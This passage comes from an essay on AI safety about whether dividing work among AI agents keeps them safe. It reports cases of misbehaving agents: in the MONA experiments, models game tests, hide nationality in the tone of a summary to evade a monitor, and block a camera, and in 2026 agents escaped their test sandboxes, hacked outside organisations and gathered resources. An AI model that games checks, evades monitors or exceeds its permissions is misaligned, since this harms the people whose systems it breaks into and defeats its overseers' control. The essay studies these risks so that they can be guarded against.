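He also worried about which answers would reach the top of a very large tree. Someone in the tree may ignore the assigned question and send up an alarming, persuasive message. If people at each level pass on whatever they find most convincing, the person at the top receives the most persuasive messages out of an enormous number, whether or not they are true.

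In the discussion that followed, Wentworth agreed that production lines and markets for interchangeable goods divide production well. But he objected that a plan for making AI safe would require dividing every subproblem, and that a single one people couldn't divide would ruin the plan. If 1 in 100 subproblems can't be divided, a project with 200 subproblems has only a 13% chance of avoiding them all.

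Another participant replied that companies do things that individuals can't, and that among start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator, the value at sale rises roughly in line with the number of employees. Wentworth thought that value caused hiring more than hiring caused value, and recalled that Instagram had about 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. Someone else estimated, from a handful of projects, that a team's output grows with the square root of its size. A team of 100 would then produce ten times as much as one person, which is only a tenth as much per person but more than enough for amplification. Wentworth didn't deny that larger teams get more done, but he doubted that they could if nobody on the team did a large share of the thinking.

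Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, pointed out that economists attribute many organisational failures to conflicting interests, whereas copies of one person share the same values. Wentworth answered that even people who agree need ways to pass on information. A third participant supported Wentworth with the example of a shared house during the COVID-19 pandemic, where housemates who trusted each other still spent hours every week negotiating rules about safe behaviour. They saved most of that time by charging each person for the estimated risk of their own choices. Wentworth did accept that AI copies have one advantage, since designers can work out a careful procedure once and have every copy follow it.

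His objection is strongest against schemes like HCH, which give each person very little time. Drexler's leaf tasks can be much larger. If the team designing a satellite's power system meets a subproblem that nobody can divide, the coordinator can give all of it to one capable AI system for a month, with a fixed computing budget. The project can then continue, but the system would need much broader knowledge and much more uninterrupted time than a person working a ten-minute shift.

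### Whether insight survives division

Eliezer Yudkowsky has doubted that many people, each thinking briefly about a fragment of a subject, can together match the insight of one person who understands the whole. If he is right, division would be worse than inefficient for some problems, because no number of short shifts would be enough to solve them.

An engineer in the discussion of Wentworth's essay gave a practical version of this argument. On a project involving lasers, the engineer had worked on the algorithms, the hardware specifications and the customer's requirements, without being the best person for any of them. Sometimes the best fix for a laser problem was a different algorithm. A problem with a chip might disappear once someone realised the customer didn't need something in the specification. Ten people could do such work by constantly explaining things to each other, but 100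 people with a tenth of the time each would have failed.

A planner that looked at one subgoal at a time also couldn't find the shortest plan in the block puzzle described earlier. Engineering projects deal with this by having some people look across several parts, as when Fermi's engineers chose a threshold that balanced two conflicting requirements. This is still division of labour, but the coordinators have to understand more than summaries.

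### Errors that nobody can locate

Debate between two AI systems is closely related to amplification. In the form meant for hard questions, the debaters break their arguments into smaller and smaller claims until a person can judge one. Its proponents hoped that an honest debater would lead the judge directly to the flaw in a false argument, however large.

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, report that this hope failed when they tried debate with people. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could find. They call these obfuscated arguments and illustrate them with RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. Computers can quickly show that it isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater picks some number *X* and argues:

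1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than *X*.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than *X*.
3. Therefore it has no prime factors.

The honest debater knows that one of the first two claims must be wrong, but cannot reliably tell which without being able to factor the number. The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about a correct argument, that there must be an error in it somewhere.

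Suppose a false argument has a million steps and one flaw. A judge who checks 1,000 steps at random has a 0.1% chance of finding the flaw. The false argument therefore passes 99.9% of the time, and a sound one always passes, so the judge learns almost nothing from a pass. Voting on each step doesn't help either, because voters will correctly judge the other 999,999 steps to be sound.

The number puzzle is artificial, but Barnes and Christiano could build similar arguments for every physics question they were studying. They concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for flaws or robust enough to hold up despite a few. They thought this might seriously limit both debate and amplification. An expert may be justifiably 90% sure of something but unable to write out an argument that a layperson could check, because the expert's confidence rests partly on experience.

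*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a partial answer. One AI system, the prover, divides a claim into subclaims. Its opponent, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true and no longer has to find the false one. The prover can challenge an estimate as too high or too low.

If one of 100 subclaims is false and neither side can tell which, the estimator can say that each is 99% likely to be true. Those estimates imply about one error among the 100, so the prover hasn't established the main claim. The prover can no longer win by hiding the flaw, because it would have to know where the flaw is to show that a particular estimate is wrong.

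A dishonest estimator can still make a sound argument look unreliable by giving 99% to each of 100 true subclaims, even though each estimate is off by only one percentage point. The mathematical guarantee therefore requires the argument to be stable, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities don't change the conclusion. Long arguments in which every step has to be right may not be stable. People using this method might therefore reject some true answers, which is usually better than accepting false ones.

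### AI-produced mathematics in 2026

AI systems have now proved theorems that the best mathematicians had failed to prove, which makes mathematics a much harder test of divided thinking than ten-minute programming puzzles. There is little public evidence of how the work on most of these proofs was organised. Two related cases are better documented, and both concern the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

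In August 2026, a research version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, tried to prove the hypothesis and failed. But it made significant progress on a related problem, according to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*. On its second attempt, Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran 2,400 commands and wrote hundreds of short programs. According to Anthropic, two of its mathematicians then examined the work, while Claude and another employee translated it into Lean.

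That search was divided into many smaller tasks under an orchestrator, but it is less clear that the insight was divided too. Dozens of agents can test ideas and run calculations for one agent that keeps track of the whole problem, much as laboratory staff do for a scientist.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the full Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a *Quanta Magazine* report that describes months of repeated work guided by an expert. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which he started the search in an easier kind of mathematics, then moved it to another kind where he thought two ideas could be combined. Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. This sounds much more like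 one long effort by a person and an AI system who both knew the whole problem than like a tree of people answering small questions.

The same *Quanta* report contrasts Alpöge's work with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. These results don't show whether hard thinking can be divided, because a single prompt can start one long chain of reasoning or hundreds of agents.

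Checking the Riemann proof, by contrast, was divided as finely as possible. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians used several proof-checking programs to verify every step. No current model could keep that much code in its context, so Claude almost certainly wrote it over many separate runs. This is the kind of argument that worried Barnes and Christiano, because it has far too many steps for a person to search for a flaw. A flaw couldn't go undetected here because the programs checked all the steps instead of a sample.

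The checking made the result certain but did little to help people understand it. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". This may be acceptable for a theorem, but not for a plan for a new power grid, because the people approving it need to know what it would do.

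*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reaction from Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". For such work, people could give one system a long, undivided assignment with a deadline and a computing budget, then divide only the checking. Research strategy and policy mostly lack a definite test, so people would have to judge the reasoning itself. Ought's judges found that hard even with reviews a page long.

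## Whether a bounded task keeps an AI's aims bounded

People can give an AI system a deadline and a computing budget, but a system that would do better with more time or computing power has a reason to get around those limits. Whether it tries depends on its aims, which may differ from the task people gave it.

### The overfilled cauldron

Yudkowsky uses the word "task" for a goal that an AI can satisfy completely with limited effort, in a limited time, by affecting a limited part of the world. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is not a task in this sense, and neither are some goals that sound modest.

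His example comes from Disney's version of *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, in which Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron and it keeps fetching water until the workshop floods. Suppose the broomstick is a very capable AI system that scores 1 if the cauldron is full at 1 pm and 0 if it isn't. The task looks bounded because the broomstick can't score more than 1 and nothing after 1 pm counts.

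The broomstick maximises its expected score, which equals the probability that the cauldron is full. After the first filling the cauldron looks full, but the broomstick's camera might be faulty, so it puts the probability at 99%. If each extra bucket halves the remaining doubt, the expected score after *n* extra buckets is

1 − 0.01/2ⁿ.

The probability that the cauldron is full is 0.995 after one bucket and about 0.99999 after ten, but it never reaches 1. Another bucket always raises it slightly, so the broomstick keeps adding water and floods the workshop. For the same reason, the broomstick would gain by guarding the cauldron or stopping Mickey from interfering.

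Now suppose the broomstick's goal is to carry out any plan with at least a 95% chance of leaving the cauldron at least 90% full. Filling the cauldron once is good enough. A plan with a 99.999% chance is no better than one with a 95% chance, so the broomstick has no reason to fetch more water. Yudkowsky thinks that, as far as anyone knows, this goal does qualify as a task.

The goal still isn't safe, because a plan that floods the whole workshop also meets the standard. The goal gives no reward for excess but allows it, so designers would have to add limits on effort and side effects.

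Subtracting points for effort is one way to do that. If the penalty is 0.001 points per bucket, the third extra bucket is worth fetching because it raises the probability by 0.00125. The fourth raises it by only 0.000625, so the broomstick stops at three. But this works only for the kinds of effort that somebody thought to penalize. If there is a penalty for fetching buckets but none for recruiting a second broomstick, the first broomstick will recruit the second.

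Bounding the main goal isn't enough if some part of the system has an unbounded goal. The broomstick might contain a process that tries to make its memory as efficient as possible. Even after the cauldron is full, that process could always use more computing power to look for a better arrangement. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Limited AGI*, warns that reasons to become more capable would arise throughout such a system, and that designers would presumably have to remove every one. They also couldn't simply build a weak version of one ability, because a general AI system has no separate, handmade module for thinking about cars or planes.

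### Drexler's argument about power-seeking

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2014 that agents with very different final goals would tend to share some intermediate ones. They would try to keep existing, keep their goals unchanged, become more intelligent, improve their technology and acquire resources. These are called convergent instrumental goals, and they are a main reason to fear that a capable AI system would seek power without being asked.

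Drexler argues in his 2019 report that systems with bounded tasks are an exception. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Convergent instrumental goals are useful only to a system whose final goals are open-ended in scope and duration.
2. Practical tasks are bounded in scope and duration, or can be. This includes the tasks of developing, supplying and monitoring other AI systems.
3. Almost any level of intelligence can serve almost any goal, so a superintelligent system can have a bounded task as its goal.
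4. Superintelligent systems can therefore do practical work without having any reason to seek power.

The third premise is Bostrom's own "orthogonality thesis". People usually cite it as a reason for worry, since it implies that a highly intelligent system could have a terrible goal. Drexler points out that such a system could equally have a small goal, such as translating a sentence. A system with a goal that small would waste effort by gaining resources for the long term.

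In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler accepts that a system persistently pursuing unbounded goals would tend to preserve itself and gain resources, and might get around its constraints, but he denies that high capability requires such goals. Evolution gave animals a drive to survive because those that didn't survive left no descendants, whereas developers select AI models for how well they perform tasks.

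The 2019 argument shows only that a very capable system can have bounded aims. For safety, people need to know that a system will have bounded aims when its tasks are bounded. Drexler makes this stronger claim in the later essay, writing that "bounded tasks don't engender convergent instrumental goals" and that finishing on time and on budget isn't an open-ended objective.

### Gains that arrive before the deadline

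The first premise fails if an agent can benefit quickly from extra resources. For example, an agent with ten hours to find a flaw in a program might have a 60% chance of success if it stays within its limits, but a 90% chance if it spends the first hour taking over more computers without permission.

An agent that cares only about success gains the equivalent of 0.3 successes by breaking the limit. If monitors catch this one time in five, the penalty must outweigh 1.5 successes (0.3 ÷ 0.2) to deter the agent. If they catch it 19 times in 20, a penalty equivalent to about a third of a success is enough.

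The deadline does rule out slow strategies, such as spending a year building up influence. This advantage of small tasks shrinks as agents learn to do more in ten hours.

Dividing a project into subtasks tightens the bounds on each agent. This helps answer a reader of Drexler's 2023 essay who pointed out that a single agent can have a budget and a deadline too. A single agent with a year to design a satellite has time to put a lot of effort into acquiring extra resources and still benefit from them. An agent with ten hours to design a bracket has much less time to do this, and it also needs less information and authority.

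In Drexler's account, the assignment includes the limit on resources, so an agent that took over extra computers would fail at its task even if it found the flaw. That holds only for an agent that aims at the whole assignment, including the limits, because an agent that aims only at finding the flaw will see the limits as obstacles.

Some tasks consist of gaining resources or influence. Another reader of the 2023 essay asked how Drexler's approach would handle sales, political messaging and dividing a company's budget. A salesperson with a one-week deadline still has a reason to mislead customers that week. In these cases, nearly all the protection has to come from limits on methods.

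### Assignments and learned aims

Developers train a model by reinforcement learning on many tasks and later give it assignments in words, so an assignment is not written into the model as its goal. A model that has learned to finish each task properly and one that has learned to get a high score by any available means will behave identically, except on tasks where cheating also earns a high score.

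A model trained only on small tasks with definite ends could still learn an aim that carries over from one task to the next, such as "get a high score." That aim gives the model no reason to stay within a budget unless exceeding the budget reliably lowers the score.

Drexler expects more training to correct this, but it can do so only if developers notice when a system goes off-task. In the later essay, he lists reward hacking (getting the reward without doing the intended work) and deceptive alignment (behaving well to conceal different aims) among the risks that remain. He calls them engineering and governance problems and says they don't inevitably follow from capability. Even if he is right, it remains an open question whether anyone has solved them.

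### Soares's dilemma

In July 2022, Soares replied to an imaginary version of Drexler and warned readers that he was probably misunderstanding the real one. He expected that if AI were divided into separate services, either none would contain "the heart of intelligence" and they would be too weak to matter, or one would be generally intelligent enough to pose the whole alignment problem by itself. He also expected other people to build undivided systems, which would become dangerous before anyone could use the limited services to prevent it.

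Another writer later quoted the dilemma, and Drexler replied in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies* that he had never assumed the parts must have limited intelligence. When someone else asked what weak systems could do to stop stronger ones from destroying the world six months later, Drexler said that so-called weak systems could excel at time- and resource-bounded tasks in engineering design, strategic planning and testing defences against simulated attackers.

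These replies address the worry that the services would be useless. The mathematics of 2026 also supports Drexler on this point, since AI systems have proved some of the hardest theorems, and proving a particular theorem is a task with a clear end. But allowing very intelligent parts raises Soares's other worry. If one part is superintelligent, its safety depends on whether its aims are as limited as its assignment, and dividing the labour does not guarantee that.

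### An agent with no use for the outside world

Some researchers have tried to make an agent's aims short-range by changing what it is rewarded for. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) presents a design for an idealised agent that would have nothing to gain from power over the outside world, however intelligent it became.

The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and every remaining step earns zero reward. The agent chooses actions to maximise only the current episode's reward. It can't affect anything outside until the operator leaves, and by then it can earn no more reward from that episode.

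A human mentor sometimes chooses the agent's actions so that the agent can learn from them. The agent asks the mentor to do this when it expects to learn a lot, and the probability that it asks falls towards zero over time. Cohen and colleagues proved that, in the long run, the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. They expect it to do far better, for example by proposing groundbreaking cancer research after reading enough relevant data.

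This is a counterexample to the idea that any sufficiently intelligent agent will seek power. But nobody can build the agent, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternative worlds. The safety result also depends on further assumptions and describes the agent's eventual behaviour, so it gives less assurance about early episodes.

The design also restricts the kind of work the agent can do. It could propose a cancer treatment but couldn't run the clinical trial, since that would mean acting outside the room and waiting for results. The agent could still gain by deceiving the operator during an episode, because the operator controls the rewards.

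### Training one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a more practical method at Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise its reward now plus the rewards it can expect later:

*r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …

Here *γ* is a number up to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. This teaches the agent to prepare for later rewards, including by cheating. MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains each action only on

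immediate reward + approval.

The overseer bases the approval on an estimate of how useful the action will be later, without seeing what it leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer.

In one experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned a reward for correct tests and another for passing them, but nothing for tests that covered the whole problem. With invented numbers, its choice looks like this:

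| | Thorough tests | Easy tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the tests | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Later reward for passing them | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Total that ordinary training counts | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| What MONA counts when the model writes the tests | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Ordinary training rewards the model for writing easy tests, while MONA gives it no reason to prefer them. In ten training runs of each kind, the ordinary models learned to write very simple tests and got high measured rewards, but their programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA models got lower measured rewards but wrote better programs.

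In another experiment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then accept or reject it based on the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

The ordinary models never set off the monitor but still scored higher than they could have without knowing the nationality. They had learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary. In one pair of applications that were identical except for nationality, the model described a Welsh woman's finances favourably and an English woman's with doubt. The MONA models scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing it didn't affect their decisions.

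In the third experiment, an agent on a simple grid earned a point for each block it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it saw a block go in. Agents trained to look many steps ahead learned to block the camera with one block and then score with both. MONA's agents, which look one step ahead, didn't. When the overseer's approval was less accurate, the agent needed to look further ahead to do well, but it still did the job without cheating if it looked a moderate number of steps ahead.

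The cheating came back when approval depended on results. For the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model finish the job and used the copy's score as the approval. The agent learned to pass hints about nationality to the copy. Overseers therefore have to judge a step by whether it seems like a good idea, before they know how it turned out.

That rule is also the method's main drawback. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved the move, so a program trained with MONA would have had trouble learning it. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, because they thought the risks from those systems were too small to justify the loss of performance.

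MONA doesn't stop cheating that takes only one step, such as flattering the user or writing a program that contains the expected answers. It also gives an agent a reason to make its actions look good to the overseer. It only removes a reward for long-range schemes, so a model that picked up long-range aims elsewhere in training might keep them.

### Agents that left their test environments

Evidence from real systems was available by 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what happened that July during tests of several models' hacking ability. Each task required an agent to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden answer. The tasks were narrow and had a clear end, and the agents worked in environments that were supposed to isolate them from the internet.

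Agents got out of these environments, made unauthorised contact with each other and reached the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI, a main motive was to find answers to the test. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for these tests, and most of the activity came from an internal model that it didn't plan to release.

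Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some tasks may have had no solution. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. This fits the arithmetic of the ten-hour agent, because when the chance of success within the limits is close to zero, almost any scheme outside them looks more likely to succeed.

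Many agents already had the right answer, but some went on attacking Hugging Face for days because they had read about the test online and believed the grader would also check how they had found the answer. They were in much the same position as the broomstick, which has filled the cauldron but can't be certain that it counts as full. OpenAI's grader didn't check how they had found the answer, and the extra work didn't raise their scores.

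Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and information that might be useful to the group. One wrote in its reasoning, "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". Gaining resources for general use is on Bostrom's list, and here it arose from thousands of steps towards small, finite goals. Agents sometimes noted that their actions were probably outside the intended scope, but continued anyway. Still, OpenAI's account attributes the behaviour to the test and to influence from other agents, and describes no plan for lasting power.

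Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. An outside company's test environment had been left connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic found the three cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). That is about one incident per 47,000 runs. The rate for ordinary use should be much lower, since these were hacking tests without the usual safeguards.

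More cases followed in August. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute had seen OpenAI and Anthropic agents take unauthorised actions, including trying to trick a person into running malicious code. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed two further escapes at about the same time.

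The Claude incidents are harder to interpret than OpenAI's. The models had been told that their surroundings were simulated and that they had no internet access, and one fictional target had the same name as a real website. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives Anthropic's preliminary view that the models explained away signs that the systems were real, and were also willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both tendencies in earlier system cards, the reports developers publish on a new model's behaviour.

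### How cheating in training spreads

To study where such behaviour comes from, Anthropic also trained a large model on 80 of its own training environments that models could cheat in. The model became strongly motivated to score well. In simulations, it broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems, tampered with its own reward and tried to get around monitoring. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less.

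This is the best evidence here that small tasks can produce an aim that isn't confined to any of them. The model learned to cheat on one set of tasks and then behaved much worse on others. The result doesn't show that bounded tasks normally have this effect, since Anthropic chose environments with known faults. Training designed to improve a model's behaviour substantially reduced the problem.

But faulty environments are common. When Anthropic paused changes to its training environments for about a month in April 2026, it flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. Its Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in 2025, tended to cheat, and the company didn't detect this until late in training. OpenAI likewise found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the environment became more frequent during a training run that contributed to its model, and that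 the training then reinforced them.

Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that a task can be solved before assigning it, and to watch agents' actions as they happen. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still applies if someone has left a connection open. In that case the statement "You do not have internet access" would be false, and a model given it may conclude that whatever it has reached isn't the internet.

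A model also needs an acceptable way to fail. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible. Suppose a success earns 1 point and an honest report of failure earns 0.2. An agent with no legitimate solution and a 10% chance of cheating successfully will score higher on average by reporting failure. But if cheating works half the time, the agent will score higher by cheating unless monitors catch it. The agent will also give up on any legitimate task it has less than a 20% chance of solving, so developers who want agents to attempt very hard problems will be tempted to set the reward for reporting failure too low.

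## Whether limited parts make a limited whole

Suppose every agent in the satellite project keeps to its assignment. None takes over extra computers, and each delivers a part that passes its check. The satellite could still fail, or the project as a whole could do something nobody would have approved.

A group of agents can also do far more than any one of its members. People divide work for this reason, but it means that testing agents individually reveals little about what the group can do. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear as a patchwork of less capable agents that pass work to each other. In their example, one agent searches for company filings, another extracts the figures and a third analyses them. An orchestrator then writes a financial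 report that none of the four could have produced alone.

There might be no clear moment when such a network becomes generally capable, since the only change might be a better orchestrator. The Google DeepMind researchers suggest watching for tasks that the network can routinely do but no single member can. They also see a safety advantage, because people can regulate transactions between agents more easily than the reasoning inside one very capable model. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) points to the remaining gap between verifying each agent and assuring the safety of the whole system.

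### Accidents without a broken part

NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in December 1999, ten weeks after it lost the Mars Climate Orbiter. The lander's software had to shut down the descent engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. A magnetic sensor in each of the three legs detected contact with the ground. These sensors tended to give a brief false signal when the legs unfolded during the descent. Engineers knew this, but it wasn't in the software requirements, so the software's designers didn't allow for it.

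Leveson writes in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* that the software probably mistook the false signals for a landing. When it began to use the sensor data, at an altitude of 40 metres, it would have shut down the engines, and the lander would have hit the ground at 22 metres per second. According to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, the review board found compelling evidence for this explanation but had no flight data to confirm it.

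The orbiter's software had violated a written interface specification, whereas the lander's sensors and software both worked much as their designers expected. The lander's software was also required to protect against a premature touchdown signal and failed to do so, but the requirements left out the fact that the legs would normally produce one.

Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats safety as a property of the whole system. In most of the five spacecraft accidents Leveson studied, the components met their specifications and the harm came from their combined behaviour.

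The sociologist Charles Perrow had identified two conditions for such accidents in *Normal Accidents* (1984). One is complex interaction, in which parts affect each other in ways that operators don't expect or can't see. The other is tight coupling, in which one event quickly leads to the next, leaving little time to step in. Perrow thought that systems with both features, such as nuclear power plants, would inevitably have occasional serious accidents. Tight coupling requires central control and rehearsed responses, but complex interactions require people on the spot who can improvise, and an organisation can't easily have both. Researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control replied that some organisations run complex, hazardous operations for years with very few accidents.

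Even two simple programs can interact badly. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) mentions two pricing programs on Amazon that kept responding to each other's prices in 2011 until both listed a biology textbook for $24 million. Suppose one seller always charges 1% less than its rival, while the rival always charges 25% more than the first. Together, the rules raise the price by about 24% per round, so a $100 book passes $24 million after 59 rounds. A price ceiling in either program would prevent this, but the need for one is easy to miss unless somebody considers both rules together.

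*Introduction to System Safety* (2013), in NASA's *ASK Magazine*, describes the main concern of system safety as managing the hazards of the whole system rather than eliminating component failures. For the lander, an analyst could have started with an outcome to avoid, such as the engines stopping above the ground, and worked back through its possible causes. This would have led to the leg sensors and to a rule that the software must ignore any signal from before the final approach. *Integrating Safety into System Engineering* recommends recording which goal or constraint each design decision serves, and why. Anyone who later changed the sensors could then see that the engine shutdown depended on them.

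An analysis of this kind covers only the hazards that people think of. A thousand parts can form about 166 million different groups of three, so nobody can examine every combination. Leveson warns that software already allows engineers to build systems whose interactions they can't fully anticipate. If the parts are AI agents, someone would also have to review the analysis whenever a new model took over a role, because the new model might behave differently.

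### Small risks and permissions that add up

Harm can also build up from tasks that have no effect on each other. If each of 1,000 tasks has an independent 0.1% chance of causing serious harm, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%.

A manager who approves every task because a 0.1% risk of serious harm seems acceptable has approved a project that will probably cause serious harm. Keeping the whole project's risk to 1% would require a risk of no more than about 1 in 100,000 for each task.

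Dividing the work more finely helps only if the risk per task falls too. If each of 10,000 tasks has a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm, at least one is almost certain to cause it. Cutting the chance per task to 0.01% lowers the overall chance to 63%, the same as for 1,000 tasks at 0.1%.

The 1,000 tasks might instead share a single fault, with a 0.1% chance that all of them are harmful and a 99.9% chance that none are. The average number of harmful tasks is one in both cases, so the average doesn't show whether a project has frequent accidents or a small chance of catastrophe.

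Small losses of accuracy accumulate too. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles, and tested after each rewrite whether the text still answered ten factual questions. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. An editor checking one rewrite at a time might accept the average loss of about 6%. Newer models would probably lose less, but a long enough chain could still produce a bad article.

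Limits on each task don't control totals like these. The table gives invented limits for a project with 1,000 tasks:

| | Limit on each task | What all the tasks could do | Shared limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $1,000 | Spend $1 million | One account with $200,000 |
| Access | 100 customer records | Read 100,000 records | 2,000 records for the whole project |
| Effects | Three emails to a supplier | Send one supplier 3,000 emails | Ten emails per supplier per week |

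To enforce a shared limit, software has to process every request and deduct its amount from a common total before approving it. If two agents each check the account, find $1,000 left and then spend it, together they exceed the limit even though both followed the rules.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) recommends that an agent pass on only those of its own permissions that a subtask needs. No agent in a branch of the task tree can then open a file that the branch's coordinator couldn't open. But this doesn't control quantities such as money, which the software has to divide among the subtasks, as with a recursive agent's steps. The paper also recommends writing permission rules as code, so that an organisation can check their combined effect before it starts any agents.

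The information that systems reveal is harder to add up than the money they spend. Differential privacy limits how much a result computed from a database can reveal about any one person. If the privacy loss is ε, including that person's data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most exp(ε). For a system with ε = 0.5, the factor is at most 1.65. If ten such systems use the same people's data, their losses can add up to 5, and the factor can reach 148. Systems that each meet their own standard may therefore reveal a great deal together. Hammond and colleagues warn that this can happen quickly when nobody controls how many systems deal with the same users.

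*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes circuit breakers for networks of agents, like the rules that halt trading when share prices move too fast. Software would watch totals such as the number of transactions per minute and the computing power that one group of agents holds. If a total rose too fast, the software could slow down particular agents or pause all nonessential activity. Because Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to learn to stay just below any fixed threshold, they propose changing the thresholds and keeping them secret. This would also make it harder for a well-behaved agent to know what it may do. Circuit breakers can also react only to totals that someone has decided to measure.

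### Workers who can't see the purpose

Limiting what workers know can protect a project but also make it more dangerous. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted each of them to know everything they needed for their own job and nothing else. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, young women operated uranium-separating machines by keeping needles on dials within set ranges, without knowing what the machines did. Most workers learned what they had been helping to make from the news of Hiroshima.

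The secrecy created a hazard at Oak Ridge. The physicist Richard Feynman later recalled that people there were storing uranium without knowing that too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction. Feynman told the officers in charge that the Los Alamos laboratory couldn't take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the workers learned how the material behaved. The officers agreed to explain it to them.

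People who knew the purpose of the project could also object to it. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944 after learning that Germany wasn't building a bomb. In July 1945, 70 scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory signed a petition against using the bomb on Japan unless Japan had first refused publicly stated surrender terms. These objections didn't change the outcome, but the machine operators at Oak Ridge couldn't raise them at all because they didn't know what the project was for.

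An AI agent with a small task may be in the operators' position. *Intelligent AI Delegation* borrows the term "zone of indifference" from management theory for the range of instructions a worker carries out without question. For current models, this zone covers nearly anything that doesn't trigger a safety rule. When one agent instructs a second, which instructs a third, a harmful instruction can pass down the chain because each agent finds its own piece acceptable. People can exploit this by splitting a harmful request into parts that look innocent.

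Drexler recommends giving each system only the information its task requires, partly because systems that know little about their wider circumstances will find it harder to work together against people. But the same restriction makes them less likely to notice that a project is harmful. Giving them more information means a well-behaved agent can object to such a project, but also helps an agent with bad aims make better plans.

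Better-informed workers will also raise false alarms. Suppose 1 task in 1,000 contributes to something harmful, and informed agents object to 90% of the harmful tasks and 2% of the harmless ones. A project with 1,000 tasks would then produce about 21 objections, and on average fewer than one would be justified. People who receive many false alarms tend to start approving requests without reading them. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore let routine work proceed uninterrupted and ask for human attention when the stakes or the uncertainty are high.

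A project can avoid part of this trade-off by limiting the information most workers get and showing a few reviewers the combined plan and results, where harm is easiest to recognise. The reviewers could stop the work but would have no tools for carrying it out. This is a good safeguard against unintended harm, but it is much weaker when the purpose itself is harmful, because the people who chose the purpose will usually choose the reviewers too.

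### Collusion between components

All of these safeguards assume that the agents who check the work aren't secretly cooperating with the agents who do it. Drexler argues that such collusion would be fragile even among superintelligent systems, and that designers can easily disrupt it. His 2019 report lists conditions that make it easier or harder:

| Condition | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
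| If one refuses to take part | The scheme still works | The scheme fails |
| Histories and aims | Similar | Different, or opposed |
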